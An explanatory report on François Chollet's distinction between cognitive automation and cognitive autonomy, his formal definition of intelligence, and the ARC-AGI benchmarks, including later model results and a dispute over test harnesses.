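# François Chollet's distinction between cognitive automation and cognitive autonomy

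## What Chollet means by automation and autonomy

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argues that today's AI automates human skills but is not a mind. He calls it cognitive automation, meaning software that performs tasks people normally do, using rules people wrote or examples they supplied. Cognitive autonomy, which he says does not exist, would be an artificial mind that adapts to situations its makers did not foresee, sets its own goals and exists for its own sake. Chollet argues that improving automation will only produce better automation, and that nobody should expect current AI to develop a will and take over the world.

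People listen to Chollet's criticism of AI partly because he builds the technology himself. In 2015 he created Keras, a code library that saves programmers most of the work of building a deep learning system. AIFans, in its profile *François Chollet*, ranks it as the most widely used tool of its kind. He worked at Google for years. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, the first of a series of puzzle tests meant to measure whether a system can solve problems it has not encountered before, and in 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a yearly competition on it. His website also describes him as a co-founder of Ndea, a research company, and lists "algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction (i.e. general intelligence)" first among his interests. So he wants to build a thinking machine, but he believes the field has mostly been building something else.

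### Some terms

For its first few decades, AI relied mainly on rules that programmers wrote by hand to cover each case, an approach researchers call symbolic AI or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"). This was good enough for chess but failed for recognizing images or translating speech, because nobody could write down the rules.

In deep learning, an engineer collects many inputs paired with the right answers, such as labeled photographs, and sets up a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program runs the formula on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Practitioners call this adjustment learning, as Chollet explains in *What is deep learning*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025). It is curve fitting, like drawing a line through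 a scatter of points, but with a far more flexible line. Engineers normally freeze the weights once training ends.

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is an enormous curve of this sort fitted to text. It is trained to predict the next word of a passage, and because the text already contains that word, nobody has to label the data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with human-level ability in all areas, but ARC Prize defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

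### The essay of November 2022

Chollet set out the distinction in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, which he posted to his Substack newsletter on November 28, 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Chollet begins by saying that science fiction novels and films have taught the public to picture AI as agents that may pursue their own goals and eventually turn on their makers. He calls this the Frankenstein archetype and thinks it has nothing to do with the technology. He instead describes three kinds of AI that people could build.

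In cognitive automation, a programmer encodes human abstractions in software and uses the software to do human tasks. This describes nearly all the AI that existed when Chollet wrote. It includes both hand-coded rules and deep learning, though histories of AI tend to present them as rivals. Chollet sees deep learning as just the more practical way to put human knowledge into a machine, because examples can convey what nobody knows how to spell out.

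He describes the learned curve as an "interpolative database". A curve fitted to the sizes and prices of a thousand apartments does not store the individual sales, but it can give a sensible price for an apartment of a new size, because that size lies between sizes that were sold. Its price for a castle would be worthless, because a castle lies far outside the data. Chollet's own example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that users can query for pictures that combine existing ones. *Future of AI*, a later chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, extends the idea to language models. On Chollet's view, a model asked to explain in a pirate's voice how to sort a list in Python retrieves the knowledge and the style, both already in its database, and applies the style to the knowledge.

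Cognitive assistance, his second kind, means using AI to help people perceive, understand and decide. Chollet says it uses the same technology as automation. Stable Diffusion is automation when it produces pictures in place of an illustrator, and assistance when it is built into a design program to extend what the illustrator can do. In 2022 he thought that such uses were "few and far between" and that AI's true potential lay in them. Because assistance differs from automation only in how people use the software, it has no bearing on whether the software has a mind, and the essay's argument is mainly about the other two kinds, automation and autonomy.

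Cognitive autonomy, the old dream of AI research, means artificial minds that could thrive without humans. Chollet writes that this belongs to science fiction for the foreseeable future.

To explain the difference, Chollet compares intelligence to a living thing and AI to an animated cartoon character. Animators can draw every frame by hand, or they can record an actor's movements and have a computer do the drawing. Likewise, programmers can code every rule by hand or use deep learning to capture patterns from data. Either way, the result is a cartoon. He considers the objection that this doesn't matter if the cartoon is realistic enough and covers enough scenes. He answers that a living thing will adapt to a changing future, whereas the cartoon can perform only the scenes someone planned.

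Taken literally, the comparison is too harsh. A cartoon plays back fixed frames, but a fitted curve, as in his own database image, gives usable answers to inputs that were not in its data. Chollet allows for this by distinguishing known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are variations that a designer anticipated without knowing their values. The builder of a pet classifier, for example, knows that photographs will vary in lighting and angle, and collects examples accordingly. Unknown unknowns are situations the designer did not anticipate. Chollet writes that automation at its best handles known unknowns over known tasks, while intelligence adapts to unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks.

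That formula has two parts, how unforeseen the situation is and how wide the range of tasks is, and a system might do well on one and badly on the other. *Future of AI* allows for this by describing "broad generalization", the ability to cope with unknown unknowns within a single domain such as driving, as a stage between today's automation and human adaptability. Such a stage is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim in the essay that intelligence and automation are "simply two different categories". He compares the hope of getting from automation to intelligence with the hope that better clocks will lead to time travel, a comparison that leaves no room for intermediate stages.

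Chollet illustrates automation with the self-driving car. By his 2022 figures, investors had put about $100 billion into the field over ten years, roughly half the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo program. By then, cars could drive themselves in a controlled subset of situations. Waymo was carrying the public in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Cruise was running a private test in San Francisco. The companies' engineers had spent years building systems with millions of lines of human-written code, rather than just feeding more data to a bigger model. Chollet's explanation is that people must plan for everything a system will meet if it cannot adapt, either by writing rules or by gathering examples, and driving involves a great many situations. By 2025 he rated autonomous driving as human-level and listed it as open to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

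Waymo's expansion does not refute Chollet, because its car, as he describes it in the textbook, still depends on a three-dimensional model of its surroundings full of assumptions that engineers coded by hand. But the expansion does show how far planning can go. A passenger in Austin cannot tell from an ordinary ride whether the car is adapting or its engineers prepared it well, because the difference would show only when something happened that nobody at Waymo had anticipated.

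### Two things called autonomy

Chollet's description of cognitive autonomy combines several properties. Autonomous minds would adapt to circumstances their creators did not foresee, set their own goals "in an open-ended way", and exist for their own sake. They might even have emotions or consciousness. These properties tend to occur together in the animals we know best, so by contrasting the cartoon with a "lifeform", Chollet suggests all of them.

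Autonomy can refer to several separate properties, two of which this report names. Adaptive autonomy means coping with situations that a system's makers did not plan for. Motivational autonomy means having and pursuing goals that nobody assigned.

A machine could have adaptive autonomy alone. In *Future of AI*, Chollet mentions the "Woz test", in which a domestic robot has to walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A robot that could do this in any kitchen, even with the filters in an unexpected drawer and an unfamiliar type of coffee maker, would be adapting in the way he says automation cannot. But it would make coffee because somebody asked, and could do nothing when nobody did.

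Chollet's own account of insects illustrates the reverse case. In the same chapter, he writes that flies and ants run behavioral programs that evolution hardcoded in their DNA, and that they are intelligent only in the sense that a thermostat is. Yet an ant forages and defends its nest without an owner or a user, and it exists for its own sake if anything in nature does. Evolution's role in setting the ant's goals doesn't rule out motivational autonomy, because evolution shaped human drives too, and by that standard nobody would have it. Real insects learn more than Chollet's account suggests (honeybees remember where the flowers are), so the example holds only for insects as he describes them.

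An ant is born with its goals rather than setting them in an open-ended way. A mind that adopted new goals as its circumstances changed would presumably have to understand those circumstances first, so this more ambitious kind of motivational autonomy may well require adaptive autonomy. It is much less obvious that adaptive autonomy requires this kind of motivational autonomy, and Chollet gives no argument that it does.

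Chollet uses a claim about adaptive autonomy to answer a question about motivational autonomy. Asked what separates a good enough cartoon from a living thing, he answers, "The difference is adaptability to the unknown," which is adaptive autonomy. But the fears he wants to dispel, of agents with their own will that turn against humans, concern motivational autonomy. His evidence about self-driving cars and the cost of training data bears on adaptation, and he presents no comparable evidence about goals. His reassurance about takeover therefore depends on the assumption that a system without adaptability must also lack a will.

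Separating adaptability from having a will partly helps Chollet's position. If adaptability does not bring a will with it, AI could become far more adaptable and remain a tool. In his textbook, he looks forward to systems that recombine what they have learned to meet new situations, and in which even the parts that engineers now code by hand will be learned, "with little or no human involvement". If a will came with that ability, Chollet would be working toward the kind of AI he tells his readers not to expect.

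### The wording before and after 2022

The underlying idea is much older than Chollet. In his textbook, he quotes Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

Chollet's own version of the distinction at first concerned only adaptation. In his July 2017 essay *The Limitations of Deep Learning*, which he summarizes on his website, he contrasted the "local generalization" of deep learning models, which cope only with situations close to past data, with the "extreme generalization" of humans, who adjust quickly to radically new ones. He expressed an idea similar to cognitive assistance in his March 2018 essay *What Worries Me About AI*, where he urged developers to give AI to users as a tool for gaining agency over their lives. The 2021 second edition of the textbook already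 had a section headed "Automatons vs. intelligent agents", according to the CoCalc notebook for its closing chapter, *Conclusions*. In the 2022 essay, he connected these ideas to the question of whether machines will have a will.

In his later posts and talks, Chollet mostly returned to adaptation. In a Twitter post that appears on the blog ruk.ca, he rejected the ideas that language models are AGI and that they are useless, describing them as a big curve fit that is very handy for a known task that matches the training data. In another post, quoted by a LessWrong user in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he said that language models cannot adapt to novelty, except when they run inside a search loop or carry out "active inference", which roughly means learning during the task itself. This large exception limits his criticism to the frozen model and leaves open what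 a bigger system built around it might do. In a talk covered by The Decoder, he similarly said that the pursuit of ever larger models had blurred the line between memorized skill and general intelligence, and that the field was now turning to systems that work out solutions to new problems.

Chollet's most recent full statement of the distinction is in the 2025 edition of the textbook, in a passage of *What is deep learning* that follows the essay almost word for word. The passage keeps the cartoon and the clock but omits the three kinds of AI and any mention of machines setting their own goals. Chollet now writes "intelligence — cognitive autonomy" as though the two terms meant the same. He also responds to the fear that AI will become "self-aware", where in 2022 he responded to the fear that it would develop a will, and he assures readers that it will remain a sophisticated tool and not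 a sentient being. Sentience is a different property from both adaptability and having a will, but the accompanying argument is still about adaptability.

In the first chapter of the textbook, Chollet writes that automation, even at its best, can handle only situations it has been trained on or programmed for. That claim has become harder to make without qualification. In a 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison collected on his weblog, Chollet called the first ARC-AGI test the most basic check possible of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored solutions. He wrote that a system that fails the test can barely adapt at all, while one that passes has at least some fluid intelligence. By then, OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, had done very well on it. In chapter 19 of the textbook, Chollet writes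 that o3 showed "signs of genuine fluid intelligence".

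## The definition of intelligence behind the distinction

Chollet defined intelligence three years before the essay, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues there that AI researchers have mostly been measuring skill, which is how well a system performs a given task. They pick a task such as chess and count every better score as progress toward intelligence. He thinks this is a mistake, because developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task to any level without making the system more intelligent.

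Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough data. Chollet's example is a hashtable, a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses. Given enough recorded play, a table that finds the closest stored situation could beat people at a video game, but it would be useless if the rules changed. Developers can also build in knowledge by writing down what to do in each case. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet uses the history of chess as evidence. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed chess as a goal for AI in the 1970s because it seemed to require reasoning, memory and study. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its method worked only for chess and similar board games, and researchers had learned little about human intelligence.

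We can reasonably infer intelligence from skill in people, because a person who plays chess well had to learn it from limited practice. With a program, we need to know how it acquired the skill. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In a June 2025 talk, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to traveling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

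### Levels of generalization

For Chollet, intelligence shows in new situations. He describes four levels of generalization, the ability to handle such situations, according to how new they are. The lowest is no generalization at all, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game, because nothing about its task is uncertain. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task after seeing many similar ones. Broad generalization extends to unforeseen situations within a single domain. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's only examples of extreme generalization are humans and possibly some other species.

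Chollet took the distinction in the 2022 essay almost word for word from this scale. In the paper, local generalization is adaptation to known unknowns within a single task or a well-defined set of tasks, and extreme generalization is adaptation to unknown unknowns "across an unknown range of tasks and domains". He reused the first description for automation and the second for intelligence, and left out broad generalization, the level between them.

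Chollet adds the condition that a situation must be new to the people who built the system as well as to the system itself. He calls generalization to such situations "developer-aware", and in effect treats the developers as part of the system. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has never processed those photographs, but they don't meet the condition because the engineer designed the rules around them. Without this condition, a company could study a test, build the answers into its software and present the result as adaptation.

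### The formula

Chollet expresses the definition as a formula. With some of the indices left out, it is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

*T* is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks under consideration. *C* is a curriculum, the series of situations in which the system learns the task. Chollet measures the fraction's three terms with algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity of something as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A solution to a task is a program, and each term is a share of that program's length.

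- *GD*, generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system still has to find for itself, given the shortest program that does perfectly in training and whatever the makers built in. Suppose a system learns addition from sums in which no column ever exceeds nine. The shortest program that fits them adds each column separately. If the test includes carrying, the difficulty is the share of the full addition program that the carrying rule takes up.
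- *P*, priors, is the share of the solution that the system had before it started learning.
- *E*, experience, is the share that the training data supply, counting only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. A system loses nothing for knowing French while it learns arithmetic.

Chollet describes generalization difficulty in words as the share of the solution that training explains, but his formula calculates the share that training leaves unexplained. His argument requires the definition in the formula.

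The other terms turn this fraction into a score for the whole scope. The threshold θ is the skill level that counts as success. The weight ω is how much the person making the comparison values the task, and *p* is the probability of each curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a task the system never learns adds nothing.

In an invented example, two programs learn a card game and reach the same skill, and every factor outside the fraction equals one. The quick learner starts with little relevant knowledge (0.1), sees a few hands (0.1), and then plays in situations its training mostly didn't cover (0.8). It scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.1) = 4. The memorizer also starts with little knowledge (0.1), but it sees millions of hands (0.9), so the test contains little that is new to it (0.1). It scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. The quick learner's score is forty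 times as high, even though the two programs are equally skilled.

The formula has no term for computing power. A program that tried every possible solution until one fit a handful of examples would need few priors and little experience, so it could score very well. Chollet's 2019 paper suggests that a fuller measure could include computing power, but in *Deep Learning with Python* he calls brute force a shortcut that makes all kinds of tasks possible "without requiring intelligence". Excluding brute force is sensible, but it changes the definition.

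### Can anyone use it?

The most detailed published criticism concerns the mathematics. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism and that nobody could calculate its terms. The terms depend on the length of the shortest program for a string, which no algorithm can find in general, or even estimate to within a fixed margin of error.

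Gurevich, a logician, also shows that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose that a whole solution is 100 units long and the part still to be found is 1 unit long, so that the difficulty is 1/100. A clumsier language that adds a million units to both lengths raises the difficulty of the same task to 1,000,001/1,000,100, close to the maximum of 1. The effect would fade for solutions much longer than a million units, but it is strongest for short solutions, such as those to the puzzles in Chollet's own test.

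One reply is to fix a single language with as little built-in knowledge as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle, though the lengths would still be impossible to compute. He concludes that the mathematics can still serve as inspiration, which is how he thinks other researchers typically use algorithmic information theory. He prefers the verbal definition. He finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence is only that. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's model, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant thinks people use "intelligence" so loosely that no model could match its ordinary meaning.

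Evaluators also have to choose a scope, meaning which tasks count and how much, and two evaluators who choose differently may rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to avoid this with a universal measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate. Chollet replies that no intelligence is universal, including ours. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one. He accepts that the scope is subjective and chooses the range of human tasks, so "general" intelligence in his sense means general by human standards. ARC Prize's definition of AGI has the same limit.

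### From the formula to a puzzle

Because nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet built a test that approximates it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which was the original version of ARC-AGI. If all test-takers start with the same basic knowledge and get the same few examples of an unfamiliar task, differences in their skill should reflect differences in how efficiently they learn.

Each task in it consists of colored grids. The test taker sees a few pairs, usually three or four, in which some rule has turned an input grid into an output grid. The test taker then gets a new input and three tries at producing the output, with every cell correct. Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones, in which letters stand for colors and dots for empty cells:

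```
Example 1           Example 2           New input

B . . .   B . . .   B . . .   . . . .   . . Y Y
B . . .   B . . .   . . . .   . . . .   G . . .
B . . .   B . . .   . R R R   . R R R   G G . .
. . R .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
```

In the first example, the blue bar stays and the red cell disappears. The rule might be to erase red, to keep the shape on the left or to keep the larger shape. In the second example, the bar that stays is red and farther to the right, so only the rule about size fits both examples. In the new input, that rule keeps the green shape of three cells and removes the yellow pair. Neither green nor yellow appeared in the examples, so a system that relied on particular colors would fail.

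Solving this requires seeing touching cells of the same color as a single object and comparing quantities. Chollet tries to limit the required knowledge to abilities of this kind, which psychologists call core knowledge and believe people are born with or acquire very early. His list covers objects, goal-directed agents, numbers, and basic geometry. It includes agents because some grids are easiest to read as, for example, something finding its way through a maze. ARC Prize says it leaves out written English because language is a cultural artifact and would give an advantage to people who know it and to AI trained on large amounts of text.

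Chollet also kept some tasks secret so that developers could not prepare for them. He admits that the test does not quantify how much generalization each task requires, which is the numerator of his formula. Without that quantity, the test shows whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples, but it does not produce the number that the formula defines. He also admits that he had not established that scores predict ability at anything else, and that his list of core knowledge may be wrong or incomplete.

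### What Chollet thinks curve fitting lacks

A person who solves the grid puzzle tries out rules and discards those that don't fit. A rule such as "find the shapes, count their cells, keep the largest" is in effect a short program. Chollet thinks a machine should work similarly. In the 2019 paper, he sketched a solver with a set of basic operations. It would search for combinations of them that turn every example input into its output, and prefer the simplest. Researchers call this program synthesis.

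The approach rests on what Chollet calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. He argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that the world's apparently endless variety comes from new combinations of a fairly small number of patterns, like the beads in a kaleidoscope. An intelligent system extracts these patterns from experience as reusable abstractions and recombines them when it meets something new. On his account, deep learning extracts abstractions but needs far too much data to do it, and a model with frozen weights cannot recombine them at all. To learn to land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few attempts.

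Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. Value-centric abstraction groups things by how similar they are. Someone who has seen many beetles forms a rough picture of each type and matches a new beetle to the closest one. Program-centric abstraction looks for exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces them with one function. Chollet thinks deep learning is good at value-centric abstraction and bad at program-centric abstraction. A network trained to sort lists of five numbers makes occasional mistakes and needs retraining for lists of ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. The sorting example is good evidence about a network that has to produce its answer directly, but weaker evidence about a larger system in which a network can write the Python and run it.

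Searching over programs also has a serious weakness, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100 operations, there are ten billion possible sequences of five operations and a hundred billion billion sequences of ten. Chollet proposes combining the search with deep learning. A deep learning model would suggest which programs are worth trying, and the search would check them exactly. Useful pieces would go into a shared library, so that no system would have to solve the same problem twice. The Decoder reports that his company Ndea is trying to build this. According to a Summify summary of a 2026 talk, he still favors program synthesis and thinks the code for true AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines.

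In the June 2025 talk, Chollet tied this technical approach to his older distinction, saying, "Search is what unlocks invention beyond just automation." In this version, automation means retrieving what a fitted curve already contains, and a system goes beyond automation by building a new program for the situation at hand.

### A difference of degree or of kind

Chollet's own definition does not support the essay's separation of intelligence and automation into different categories. The formula gives a number that can vary by small amounts, and in the 2019 paper Chollet writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property" but a spectrum. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts his definition, draws the same conclusion.

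He could answer that the scale has a zero, and that having no intelligence differs in kind from having some. This seems to be his view of the first ARC-AGI test, which he describes in *Deep Learning with Python* as "essentially a binary test of fluid intelligence". In the post that Willison collected, he added that passing reveals little about how intelligent a system is. But automation, as the essay defines it, is above zero, because it includes local generalization. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph unlike any in its training data has dealt with some novelty, however slight.

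A better defense is that retrieving a stored program and composing a new one are mechanisms that differ in kind. That is a real difference between designs, but Chollet concedes in the textbook that his two kinds of abstraction are in practice "more of a spectrum", since curves and programs can imitate each other, and the system he wants to build would mix them. The formula also does not take mechanism into account. It compares the skill a system gained with the information it started with and received, so a curve-fitting system that learned new tasks from very little data would score highly.

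Today's automation therefore falls somewhere on Chollet's own scale, and better automation could move up it. It might still stall at a low level, as he expects, but finding out would require testing systems.

The formula also has no term for whether a system has its own goals. People choose the tasks, the threshold for success and the weights, and Chollet does not model why a system pursues the goal it is given. The definition therefore covers adaptive autonomy but not motivational autonomy. An ant as rigid as Chollet describes would score close to zero, even though nobody assigned its goals.

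Some researchers think intelligence and motivation are separate. Gurevich cites the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who locates intelligence in the neocortex and emotions in older parts of the brain. Hawkins concludes that designers would have to go out of their way to "design in motivations". If he is right, a machine could become very intelligent in Chollet's sense without acquiring a will. But his conclusion comes from a theory about brains, and Chollet's definition neither supports nor contradicts it.

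## Do current AI systems adapt to what they were not prepared for?

In the 2022 essay, Chollet claimed that AI cannot solve problems far beyond those its engineers prepared it for. Results at the time on his own test, the original set of grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, supported him. His *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and that GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. Years earlier, programs that blindly tried one combination of operations after another had scored as high as 50%. Chollet's explanation was that a language model can retrieve stored programs but cannot combine them into new ones.

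In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, got about 50% on a public set of these puzzles using GPT-4o. As he explained in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had the model write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them, and kept those that reproduced the examples. Greenblatt took this as evidence that language models can reason about new problems to some degree. Chollet saw it as program synthesis, the method he had long recommended, with the model only supplying guesses for a search. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whether to credit the model or the whole system around it. The same disagreement returned on a larger scale in 2026.

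Chollet found OpenAI's o3 harder to explain in his old terms. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. Chollet wrote that it showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and that brute force alone could not account for the result. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning until it finds one that fits, and so composes a new program in English. He considered it a weakness that o3 could not test such a program by running it, and that it depended on examples of reasoning written by human experts. It still failed some very easy puzzles.

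OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so the result did not show how much of the score came from training on the puzzles.

### Practicing for a secret test

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. At least two members of the public had solved each one. The winner of that year's competition scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won a year later with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not have looked up the answers.

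Keeping test puzzles secret does not stop developers from having a system practice on similar ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that this was already distorting scores. They describe a newer kind of overfitting, in which a model gets so much practice with a type of puzzle that it also does well on hidden examples, because these resemble the public ones. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones.

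Chollet and colleagues found evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and does not mention colors, but in its reasoning during a test, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors that ARC's own files assign to those numbers. The researchers could not determine how much this exposure raised the model's score or whether Google had intended it.

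This explanation hardly applies to CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu that the same report describes. CompressARC starts as a tiny network with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved just 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but it had no earlier puzzles to draw on. It learned from a few examples by adjusting its weights, which is the curve fitting that Chollet says needs far too much data. However, Liao and Gu built assumptions about the puzzles into the network's design, so they did some of the preparation.

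### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the static puzzles with simple video games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions at each step. Nobody tells it which cells form objects, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to try something, see what changes and work out the rules.

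One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player first has to discover which shape on the screen it controls, then that some other shapes are dangerous, and then how those shapes move.

Each of the games has a fixed way to win, and the player only has to work out what it is. This report calls that adaptive autonomy. ARC Prize says that the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear," but even a perfect score would not be evidence of motivational autonomy.

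The score depends on how many actions a system uses, compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. If the baseline is 40, a system that finishes in 40 or fewer actions gets full credit, and one that needs 200 gets much less. A score of 100% therefore means matching the baseline on every level of every game. The typical person would score lower, because the baseline leaves out players who failed to finish a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

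Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The Decoder reported that the test's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then reached 7.78% on July 9, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on July 24. On September 2 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software ARC Prize ran it in.

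### The dispute over the harness

The software around a model during a test, called a harness, controls what the model remembers between steps. In July OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

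OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarizes old material, which ARC Prize's harness would delete. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.16% comes from a different, unpublished set of games, so OpenAI's result does not support the suggestion in some coverage that GPT-5.6 had beaten Opus 5.

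Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he banned harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The ban follows from his rule that a situation must be new to a system's developers as well as to the system, because a harness designed around the games contains some of its designers' understanding of them.

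Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, without any change to the model's weights. They reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, which somewhat inflates the figure. The harness also gave the model a method for approaching an unfamiliar game, and working out such a method is part of what ARC Prize wants to test.

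ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra from two harnesses. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the first pair of scores below, and Faisal gives the others.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
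|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that news coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. She also reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch. ARC Prize did not revise its scores for Astra, though it twice updated its cost estimates for the 2024 o3 runs as it got better information about prices.

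Constantin's title is too dismissive, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model remember its earlier thoughts, which the human testers could also do. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, against 35.2% in the standard harness, so memory seems to have mattered far more than long deliberation. The higher scores are better evidence about whether a complete system can adapt. The standard harness also tests whether a model can pick out what it will need later and write it down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do.

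### Adaptation or wider coverage

In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Chollet holds that building a new program for the situation at hand is invention, which he says a fitted curve cannot do. By that standard, Astra also invented, at least in these small worlds. In its notes, it created a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate the guarded maze, then another for combat and a third for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against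 what happened on screen.

Alternatively, developers may have prepared their models for a wider range of tasks, and the published scores cannot rule this out. A company can build thousands of practice games and reward a model for winning them, since software can check the result. After such training, ARC Prize's hidden games would be new examples of a familiar kind of task, which Chollet calls known unknowns.

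Some results fit this explanation well. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% and 2.55% respectively. If success on the puzzles reflected a general ability to adapt, we would expect higher scores on the games. Poor memory explains part of the gap for GPT-5.6, but with OpenAI's settings it still scored only 38.3% on the public games.

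Action counts also cannot show whether a system adapts to what it was not prepared for, because in Chollet's formula they correspond to experience and leave out priors. The games are supposed to require only the core knowledge that people share. But a model that has read descriptions of most video games may need few moves because it can guess how a new one works. Human testers have played games too, and nobody has measured how much prior knowledge helps either group.

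Evidence from other games suggests that preparation for ARC is not the whole explanation. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though knowledge of the original game gives a good idea of what to expect. The research group Epoch AI has models play a board game ten times to see whether they get better. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 are the first to improve substantially. Improvement over repeated games is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence than a single high score, because it shows learning during the task.

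### Open problems

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues made a more general version of the coverage argument. They wrote that developers could reliably automate any kind of task, without new science, if the model had seen enough relevant knowledge in training and there was a way to check its answers. They explained AI's success in mathematics and programming contests this way, and expected some new scientific results as well. But they considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction.

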